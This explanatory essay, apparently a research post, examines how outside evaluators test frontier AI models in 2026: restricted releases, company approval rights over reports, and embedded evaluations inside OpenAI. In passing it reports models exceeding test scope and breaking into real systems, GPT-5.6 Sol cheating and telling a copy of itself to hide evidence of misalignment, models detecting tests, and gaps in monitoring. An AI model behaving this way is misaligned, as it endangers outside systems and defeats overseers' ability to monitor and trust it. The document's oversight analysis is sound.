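Until 2026, researchers not invited to test a leading model could usually check the company's claims after launch. Limited releases removed that option for some of the most capable models. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations to find weaknesses in their own software.

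According to Transformer, access outside the United States was limited to the UK AI Security Institute, and foreign central banks and intelligence agencies worried about being at a disadvantage. The US National Security Agency was reportedly using the model, while CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly was not. The release thus included a government tester with expertise in AI safety, but its main purpose was defence, and an academic who studied deception in models had no obvious claim to access. Epoch AI used public evidence to examine Mythos's hacking skills in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026).

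Google similarly withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being on 30 September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). By late October, Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares commercial models, had published test results for Argon, so at least one outside tester could evaluate it. But results from a general benchmarking firm are little evidence of whether specialists in loss of control or manipulation could test it too.

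A staged release can also delay evidence. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol, it promised an expanded set of evaluation results for the broad release. The delay may be a minor inconvenience for an early customer, but anyone trying to influence the decision to release the model more widely would need the results beforehand.

Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that staff at the two companies were debating whether to keep future leading models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Such a model would also have no launch date by which the company had to finish testing, and researchers the company had not invited would have no public version to examine.

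Limited release would also make biased selection harder to detect, because uninvited evaluators could not run the same tests for comparison. It would increase the pressure on evaluators to self-censor. An evaluator who fell out with a company before a public launch would lose only a few weeks of early access before being able to buy an account, but with a restricted model, the same evaluator would lose the chance to study it at all.

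### Security incidents and tighter rules

The case for restricting access became stronger in the summer of 2026, when models went beyond the limits of tests run by outsiders. In a statement on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents, both involving deliberately weakened safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute asked models to break into a simulated network and gave them internet access so that they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It did not explicitly tell them how they could use that access. The institute found 19 cases in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which used real external accounts and services without permission, and the others involved another company's models. The evaluation began on 25 July. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

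Irregular, a security firm that tests models for OpenAI, meant to keep its exercise offline and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake connected them. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and a model broke into the site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular paused the evaluations and notified the affected parties.

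These testers were specialists, including a government institute, but they still lost control of an exercise. A company that gives outsiders a powerful model with weakened safeguards has to rely on their precautions, and strangers on the internet bear part of the risk. In response, OpenAI announced a review of how it identifies higher-risk tests and decides on requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. The review would also cover how testers isolate and monitor models, when they must stop, and how quickly they report incidents.

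Better precautions could make outside research less realistic. The UK institute had allowed internet access to imitate an attacker's working conditions, and a test without it might underestimate the danger. A government institute could also meet requirements for constant monitoring more easily than a university group with two doctoral students. Security rules could therefore exclude some testers even if OpenAI didn't consider anyone's past findings.

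The problem also came from inside OpenAI, whose own models had compromised Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August the company tightened isolation, network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. By November, OpenAI was monitoring most internal and external uses of its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company had concluded that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable systems.

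The company imposed strict controls on its own staff, and its September invitation to assessors includes authorised tests of agents under realistic conditions. Both facts make it less likely that security was a pretext for keeping critics out.

Monitoring could still affect what outsiders are willing to test. In some past evaluations, OpenAI provided "zero data retention", meaning it did not store the testers' exchanges with the model. METR did not have this protection when it read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning. A company that keeps an evaluator's prompts could train on secret test questions, deliberately or by accident. If security now requires OpenAI to watch high-risk tests more closely, evaluators may have to choose between using their best questions and keeping them secret. An independent monitor could reduce this conflict by watching for dangerous activity and reporting only incidents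 to the company.

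## What may a company change or block before findings are published?

An evaluator who has tested an unreleased model usually can't publish the results straight away. The access agreement often gives the company prepublication review, a contractual right to see, edit or approve findings before they appear. Some agreements let the company block a whole report, while others let it delete only confidential details. If the company gets only advance notice, it can object to a report but can't stop it.

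A contract may give a company much more power over a report than the company has ever used. Most documented cases involve METR, which usually discloses both the company's rights and the changes the company requested. Evaluators that don't disclose their terms may have had very different experiences.

### Excerpts the company chooses

A company has the most control over findings published in its system card, because the card is the company's own document. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI said it publishes excerpts from evaluators' reports or its own summaries, with OpenAI "having the final say". It shows evaluators any summary before release so they can point out mistakes, but OpenAI decides whether to correct them.

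When a company publishes only excerpts from an outside evaluator's report, readers can't tell what it left out or why. If the evaluator reports twelve findings and the system card includes four, the other eight might be duplicates, trade secrets or the most worrying results. Companies do sometimes publish awkward material. For example, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research had declined to give a formal assessment.

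Another developer in the survey said it had promised in advance to reproduce an outside evaluator's report in full. Readers could treat a report published on those terms as the evaluator's own words. But the same developer said it published reports after review and possible redaction, and it withheld its testers' names, so outsiders can't tell which reports it published unchanged.

OpenAI makes the final decision on what goes into its system cards, but evaluators can publish elsewhere. According to OpenAI's survey answers, they need no approval to publish tests of the released model, but results from before the release "require prior approval".

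### Approval of the whole report

In November 2025 OpenAI published extracts from its contracts with evaluators. One lets an evaluator publish research for non-commercial use if the research reveals no confidential information and has OpenAI's "review and approval in writing". Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and anything the evaluator discovers by using them. Another extract also treats the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement as confidential. Read literally, these terms would require the evaluator to get permission to publish its findings and to reveal that it needed permission.

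Some of these restrictions expire. Once the public can use a model, its outputs no longer count as those of an unreleased model. In one extract, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. But many models, including the original GPT-5, last less than two years.

METR's report on GPT-5 went through this kind of approval. METR's later reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol state that OpenAI's "comms and legal team required review and approval of this post".

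In an online comment, Lucas Sato of METR listed the material removed from the GPT-5 report: extra details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI. Sato said none of the deletions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

The checklist recorded OpenAI's assurances on matters that METR could not check itself, and METR's readers saw only a summary of them. The deletions could therefore leave METR's conclusion unchanged while making it harder for others to judge.

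Some unfavorable findings have still appeared in reports that OpenAI approved. Besides the cheating, the GPT-5.6 Sol report disclosed incidents in which the model had tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. OpenAI had described these incidents to METR and could have tried to keep them confidential. METR still warned that its evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted as robust formal oversight", because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information.

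### How a fact check differs from an approval right

In a fact check, the company reads a draft and lists what it thinks is wrong, but the evaluator decides what to correct. With an approval right, the company decides whether the report can be published.

METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information and would not require approval of conclusions about safety. OpenAI publicly describes a broader review, saying it reviews and approves publications for "both confidentiality and factual accuracy". If the people who reached the informal understanding left, or if an evaluator found something much worse than usual, OpenAI could rely on the contract instead.

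Making approval depend on accuracy is risky because evaluators and companies can disagree about judgements as well as facts. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on whether METR counted cheating as failure or success. OpenAI let METR publish both estimates, but a company could call the higher one inaccurate to make its model look less dangerous, or the lower one to impress customers.

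Checking facts with a company can make a report much better. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on its models' chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to keep suspicious thoughts out of its written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its own report.

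Anthropic also gave METR a correction in early 2026, when METR was reviewing Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic privately disclosed problems with a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed, and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that skill, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments. Without the correction, METR would have misjudged the test, and Anthropic did not need a veto to provide it.

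### Why companies want to review reports

Companies share more with evaluators if they can stop the information from spreading. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information is withheld from the public because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. Evaluators see this information and publish evidence and conclusions about the risks. METR considers it "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for accidental disclosures.

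Publishing a working jailbreak would help people misuse the model, and describing how a company monitors its agents could help someone evade the monitoring. An estimate of how much computing went into a model could help a competitor, and an evaluator might not recognise it as a secret. There is therefore a good case for letting the company review a report before publication.

An evaluator who has seen the full text can check whether a redaction fits the reason given for it. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions in Anthropic's risk reports. METR considered their scope, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced Anthropic's interests against the public's, and whether they affected any point of disagreement. In 2025, METR found that the redactions covered matters such as how Anthropic trained its models and filtered training data, and that disclosure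 would plausibly have helped competitors.

Four of the five passages Anthropic had redacted were labelled "intellectual property protection". In its March 2026 review, METR reported that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought Anthropic could release part of one passage with little downside, but agreed that publishing the redacted material would not significantly improve the public's understanding of the risk. METR's assessment is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, but it is not wholly independent because METR's comments on the redactions also went through Anthropic's publication review.

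The same fact can be both sensitive and embarrassing to a company. METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Knowing that most activity went unmonitored could help attackers as well as critics. The published review included the figure, but if Anthropic had removed it on security grounds, readers could not have known whether security was the real reason.

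Who reviews a draft also matters. Security staff and researchers are well placed to spot a dangerous detail or a factual error, while a communications team specializes in how the public will receive a report. METR did not report any pressure over tone from OpenAI's communications staff. But authors who know that communications staff will read a draft may soften it before sending it, and those edits would not appear in a record of the changes OpenAI requested.

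### Requested deletions

A narrower right lets the company remove confidential material but not decide whether the rest is published. Companies have often requested deletions while holding a broader right, as OpenAI did with METR's review of the fine-tuning experiments on gpt-oss.

OpenAI accepted recommendations from METR only if, among other conditions, it could carry them out within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the model. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI reported adopting nine of the 17. Under the contract, METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the review, the recommendations and OpenAI's response.

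METR made one material edit at OpenAI's request. It removed a reference to differences between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft, which OpenAI considered confidential. METR disclosed the removal in a footnote and did not change its conclusions.

The edit concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed. METR had asked OpenAI to set out clear criteria for classifying a model as having "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework treats a model as a serious danger. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR published this criticism, but the edit removed a comparison that might have helped readers understand it. METR described what it had removed, so readers at least know which part of the argument is incomplete.

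Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could both redact findings and block their publication. According to the March 2026 review, Anthropic's editorial control was mainly for removing sensitive information, and METR could say whether anything had been redacted. While the two were still piloting the process, Anthropic also had "the general ability to veto" publication. It used its redaction right once, when METR reworded a minor criticism that revealed too much about how the training of Opus 4.6 differed from that of Opus 4.5.

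In its Frontier Risk Report, published earlier in 2026, METR let participating companies approve which non-public evidence it disclosed, but it wanted future agreements to cover redactions only. By November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) described an arrangement in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information and METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. The next section examines this arrangement.

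### Advance notice with a deadline

Security researchers have an established way to warn companies without letting them block publication. Someone who finds a software flaw reports it privately to the maker, sets a deadline for fixing it, and may publish once the deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long allowed 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has traditionally allowed 45.

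Under a disclosure deadline, the finder can publish if the company doesn't reply in time. If the company has an approval right instead, the report can't appear until the company replies, and the contract extracts that OpenAI published contain no time limit for replying. A long delay could do almost as much damage as a refusal, because findings about a new model matter most around its launch.

The software rule does not fit pre-release testing well. Someone who finds a flaw in a program they bought has usually not signed a confidentiality agreement with its maker or learned anything from its staff, while an evaluator may have read internal documents that are still commercially valuable after 90 days. A software company can also patch a flaw, but no fix makes it safe to publish instructions for building a weapon.

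An agreement could let the evaluator publish its own test results and overall verdict after, say, 30 days, while the company kept permanent control over documents it had supplied and over hazardous instructions. The evaluator could then state that the safeguards had failed without explaining how to defeat them. Companies might respond by sharing less with evaluators, but they would not necessarily need much longer to check reports. METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max five days after sending OpenAI the preliminary version.

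Readers of a report published on these terms would know that the company had a chance to correct it and that any remaining criticism did not need the company's consent. They could be more confident that a company had not shaped the text if it had no right to review it, as with the DeepSeek and Qwen reports listed in METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. But evaluators working this way have to rely on public information and their own tests of the model.

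### Reports that never appear

Between August 2025 and June 2026, METR published seven reports or reviews that OpenAI or Anthropic had reviewed before publication. METR says the companies' reviews did not change its main conclusions. This is good evidence about those seven documents but weaker evidence about company review in general, partly because the number is so small. If companies altered the conclusions of one report in four, seven unaltered reports in a row would still occur about 13 per cent of the time.

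A larger sample would not solve the problem if it contained only published reports. Suppose evaluators write 20 reports and a company blocks three. Each of the other 17 can truthfully include a statement that the company's review did not change its conclusions. If the company had blocked none, all 20 could include the same statement. Readers would see it in every published report in both cases, so it can't help them tell whether the company blocked any.

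When a critical report is published, it shows that the company doesn't block everything unfavourable. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found inadequate evidence for Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk through automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, in which the lowest probability they could choose for the most important question was "<50% chance". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but did not ask for any redactions.

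METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's record since release. None of the seven documents concluded that a model was too dangerous to use or release. The public therefore has no example of how OpenAI or Anthropic would respond if METR wanted to publish that conclusion under one of these agreements.

Evaluators can make a blocked report easier to notice by announcing when they start work. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly during each review that it was reviewing the risk reports. If METR had announced a review and published nothing for months, journalists could have asked why. Similarly, Project Zero began in 2025 to announce within about a week that it had reported a flaw in a named product, while keeping the technical details private. An evaluator whose contract treats its terms as confidential may not be able to announce its work.

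Publishing successive versions of a review also shows how it changed. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report contained six significant criticisms and 17 minor ones, while the published version contained three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points by improving its own report, so the drop is not a sign of censorship. But readers can't compare the two versions in detail because METR gave only the totals for the earlier one.

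In 2026 METR published its original and updated reviews side by side. In the updated March review, METR dropped two significant criticisms and six minor ones after Anthropic revised its report. In May, METR removed a significant criticism because it expected Anthropic to correct its account of a staff survey. Anthropic had written that no participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but one of them had never directly answered the question. Readers of only the updated version would have seen less of what METR had found, but with both versions they can check which criticisms METR removed because Anthropic had fixed its report.

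| Company's right | Case | What changed | What readers learned about the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final say over excerpts and summaries | OpenAI system cards, according to its 2025 survey answers | Unknown, because readers can't compare the excerpts with the full reports | OpenAI's general policy |
| Approval of the whole text | METR's GPT-5 report, August 2025 | METR removed checklist details, longer reasoning extracts and background on an interim report | The need for approval, and the kinds of deletion in Sato's comment |
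| Approval, used to request a deletion | METR's gpt-oss review, October 2025 | METR removed a reference to a confidential draft | The deletion and its subject |
| Redaction, with a general veto | METR's sabotage review of Opus 4.6, March 2026 | METR reworded one minor criticism | The veto, the reason for the rewording, and both versions of the review |
| Redaction, with a general veto | METR's review of automated research risks, May 2026 | Anthropic requested no redactions | The veto and both versions of the review |
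| Advance notice without a veto | Project Zero's reports of software flaws | The maker can fix the software but can't block the report | The flaw, after the deadline |
| No review | METR's reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models | Nothing | That the developers had no involvement |

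## Does working inside a company make evaluators more or less independent?

In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four outside organisations carry out assessments inside the company. At least two of the four kept more control over their reports than METR had in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. But embedded evaluators also depend on the company for more, including computing, desks, internal records, unreleased models and the cooperation of its staff.

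### Why evaluators wanted to be inside

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a catalogue of its work, describes the versions of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 that Apollo tested as near-final. Such tests can show how a finished model behaves, but not why. If one training exercise accidentally rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, for example, the finished model might hide them in only one test in 500. A short evaluation could easily miss this, but the training records would show the faulty reward.

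Apollo Research argues that no test of a model's final version could have caught the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover everywhere its agents run and how staff respond to an alarm. An evaluator with access only to the model can't examine these procedures.

Models can recognise tests and behave better during them. In May 2026, Apollo reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness Apollo had observed. Evaluators working inside a company can partly avoid this problem by reading transcripts of models' ordinary work for company staff, where the models have less reason to suspect a test.

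Apollo wants evaluators to check specific safety claims. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four that a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern subversion, which means a model undermining the measures meant to align or control it or its successors:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
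3. The model never attempted it while company staff were using it.
4. The company would detect reasoning that led to it.

One counterexample can refute the first or third claim, but how strongly a clean sample supports them depends on how much it covers. Suppose a model's training has 20 stages, one of which rewards subversion. An evaluator who examines one stage at random has a 5 per cent chance of seeing the problem. If the company picks the stage, the chance could be lower.

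Some claims also need to be checked together. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes checking, among other things, that monitors cover all internal uses of a model and that they would detect an agent that went rogue. If monitors covered 80 per cent of internal uses and caught 90 per cent of the rogue behaviour in those uses, the company would detect 72 per cent of all rogue behaviour (0.8 × 0.9), assuming it was equally likely in every use. An evaluator who could test the monitor but not measure its coverage would report the more reassuring 90 per cent.

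### The September pledges

The Hugging Face break-in led Anthropic to pledge publicly that it would bring in independent evaluators with the same level of access as employees. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September 2026. That month, leaders of several AI companies also called for controls on the pace of the most advanced AI development, with embedded evaluators as the first step.

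Apollo Research welcomed the commitments but warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they might achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on what a company decides to build. Limited access or resources would weaken the evidence, but a company could give the findings little weight even if every report were thorough and accurate.

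The pledges left the details open. On 22 September OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). "Employee-like" was also a loose standard. An employee can usually message colleagues, search internal discussions and follow up a surprising remark. But some staff have narrow permissions, so a company could give evaluators equally narrow ones and still call them employee-like.

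Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, reported that Anthropic said it would let outside evaluators such as METR verify its safety practices and assess its models. METR's assessment of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, published in early November, shows what readers can get from such an arrangement. Under the redaction terms described earlier, readers could not check all the evidence, but they could learn which conclusions rested on redacted material.

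METR's assessment caused concern about how close leading companies were to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help, and some people called for regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR was therefore able to publish a finding with political consequences for Anthropic, which had let it in. This case is weaker evidence of how Anthropic would treat a plainly embarrassing finding, because faster research could impress investors as well as alarm legislators.

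Google had already given METR access to internal models for the Frontier Risk Report, but any company taking part could withdraw without announcing it. The September pledges made this harder for the companies that gave them, because people would notice if no evaluator arrived.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. All four have relevant expertise, and Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, called them good picks. The table compares what they will do. A dash means the table gives no term, though the contract may contain one.

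| Organisation | What it will examine | Length | What it plans to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Two reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | – | – |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks, from early December | One report, covering released models only |
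| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training | – | Findings as the work progresses |

OpenAI selected the training run that METR will study, but METR can set its own priorities within that run and sample from the model at different stages of training. It can also read the records of OpenAI's monitors and look for failures they missed. This is much more freedom than an evaluator has when it receives a finished model for two weeks. However, the assessment would not cover a problem in a smaller run. OpenAI and METR have also reached a preliminary agreement on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

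Goodfire's arrangement is different because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. It could still make models safer, but it is a weak check on the company. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Rules on assessment fees would not cover the influence a potential buyer has over a firm, though the refusal suggests that money was not Goodfire's only concern.

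Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. The published record will not include requests that Transluce considered but dropped because it expected a refusal.

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team and can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. A company needs such checks before giving outsiders access to unreleased models, but they could also exclude a harsh critic, because "conflict of interest" can be interpreted broadly. If Transluce published how many people it had proposed and how many OpenAI had rejected, readers could judge whether the vetting was routine.

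Transluce is unpaid, but OpenAI supplies its devices, office space and computing. This is a practical necessity, since OpenAI is unlikely to let sensitive records leave its own machines, and it also means Transluce could not continue the work elsewhere if the two fell out.

Both Apollo and Transluce must let OpenAI request the removal of confidential material from their reports. Apollo's terms say that OpenAI may not do this simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control of its report and can say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. It will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so the committee could see any evidence that a redaction hid from the public.

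The rule against removing unfavourable findings is useful, but OpenAI can still redact the evidence behind them. Suppose Apollo wrote that a training exercise had rewarded deception and included three extracts as evidence. OpenAI could ask it to remove all three as confidential, leaving a serious accusation that nobody outside could check. OpenAI could then dispute the accusation without addressing the evidence in public.

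Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses internally and has not released, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction protects OpenAI from revealing unreleased capabilities to competitors, but it also keeps the public from learning about some of the models that embedding evaluators was supposed to open to scrutiny. The restriction would matter more if companies began to keep their strongest models for internal use permanently, because there would be no later release that allowed Transluce to publish.

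Apollo can't publish something it learned only from a conversation with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a record, such as a log, that showed the gap. If OpenAI refused to confirm the remark, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from publication of gossip or mistakes, and it may protect the engineer too. But Apollo can prove the point without OpenAI's help only if it can see such a record.

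If Transluce disagrees with a decision about access or redaction, it first raises it with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee if that isn't enough. This lets it bypass a manager who wants to avoid embarrassment. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is part of the foundation's board, so it is not an outside arbitrator.

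### How far the access falls short

Transluce said in its announcement that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. It called the pilot a first step and said that it and OpenAI planned a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Critics focused on evaluators' conversations with staff. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Apollo can speak freely to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, but it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches its team.

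Von Arx argued that employees tell evaluators what they are missing. An approved list can make this less likely. Suppose 100 people work on a training run and five of them know that a monitor failed. If OpenAI approves ten of the 100 for Apollo to question, without regard to what they know, there is a 42 per cent chance that at least one of the five is on the list. With 30 approved, the chance is 84 per cent. Apollo would still need to ask the right question, and the employee would have to be willing to answer.

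OpenAI told NPR that no standards existed yet for embedded evaluations, that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to talk to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These are reasonable points about a first attempt. A company also has reasons to limit access, since internal messages contain security weaknesses, personal matters and commercial plans, and an evaluator might soon work for a competitor. METR, for example, has assessed both OpenAI and Anthropic.

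But Altman had promised something broader than a cautious first attempt. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge, which he saw as an apparent retreat. The pilots can be both a first attempt and a retreat, since no law forced OpenAI to run them and they give less access than Altman had offered two months earlier.

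### The dispute with Apollo

A public dispute over the pilot's scope began within three weeks. In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training", according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the "initial access" the company intended to give. He was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during ongoing discussions. OpenAI's account is plausible on timing, because its announcement had divided Apollo's work into two stages, so Apollo would not have expected to see everything in December.

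The announcement nevertheless described a much wider first stage than the one Meinke reported, which covered one part of one model's training. The promised access included selected public and unreleased models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring systems and researchers who could provide context. The main fact in dispute is whether OpenAI had decided on the narrower limit or only proposed it as a starting point. The two organisations' correspondence would probably settle this.

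Apollo had never described the pilot as a full embedded evaluation. It titled its announcement *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, and EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier judged the terms below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access offered was too limited to assess the claims Apollo had set out to test. Nightingale had criticised the programme from the start, but its conclusion follows from the claims themselves. If Apollo sees only part of one model's training, it can't tell whether training in general rewards subversion, and it learns nothing about internal use.

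Apollo could respond by publishing a narrower conclusion, for example that it found no reward for subversion in the part it examined. Other people might then misreport this as Apollo clearing OpenAI's models. Apollo's December statement, made before it had any findings, may make that harder.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

A separate conflict affected company staff who deal with evaluators. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases.

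METR and Redwood Research spent only six days inside OpenAI during that investigation. Nolan notes that critics had already faulted the company for giving METR too little time and access. METR published a detailed report in late August, about a month before the dismissals.

OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure,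 which a company would have good security reasons to protect.

Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it had dismissed him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said the company's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting work and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni said he believed OpenAI had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

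They also wrote jointly to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to The Information. Forlini reports that the leak concerned OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. The letter adds that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

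Outsiders can't tell which version is right. The researchers have their reputations to defend, and OpenAI has an interest in protecting its secrets and keeping its promise of openness. OpenAI may have withheld details to protect confidential information or the former employees' privacy, but without them, no one else can check whether it applied its rules fairly. The most useful evidence would be the written policy in force at the time, the permissions each person had, and what they sent to whom.

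The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Instead of ending that work, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later. The rules on which staff Apollo may talk to are consistent with OpenAI using the dismissals to justify reducing access, but a company might have adopted the same rules without any dismissals.

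Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, the case could affect what other employees say to evaluators. Korbak and colleagues wrote that communications about their dismissal had made people they used to work with afraid to speak. They were describing other people's feelings after leaving the company, so this is weak evidence about how many staff changed their behaviour. Some might have done so because misjudging a disclosure could lose them their jobs, whereas an evaluator would risk losing access.

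The law offers these employees little protection. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, said California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to a private safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. Private organisations vary widely in how well they keep secrets, so a general right to send them company information could do real harm.

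Employees therefore depend on the company's own rules. A clear list of approved people and topics could make conversations with evaluators more candid, because people on the list would know that talking was part of their job, but it could also make everyone else more cautious. OpenAI could reduce that caution by telling staff in writing what they may share and promising not to fire anyone for an honest mistake about the boundary.

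### What evaluators gain and what they could lose

Working inside a company lets evaluators check claims that they would otherwise have to take on trust. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it had to assume that OpenAI's assurances about training were true. An evaluator with the training records can test such assurances against them and find questions that nobody had thought to ask. In this respect, an evaluator inside the company is more independent of it than an outsider who has to rely on the company's answers.

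Close collaboration has sometimes produced findings that reflect badly on the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint work with OpenAI showing that, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour what a grader would reward over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leaders. Apollo needed OpenAI's cooperation to obtain this result about the company's training methods.

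Apollo's catalogue lists 16 assessments that appeared in companies' system cards between August 2024 and July 2026. Twelve concerned OpenAI's models, three Anthropic's and one Meta's. Apollo would therefore lose far more from a break with OpenAI than from a break with any other company.

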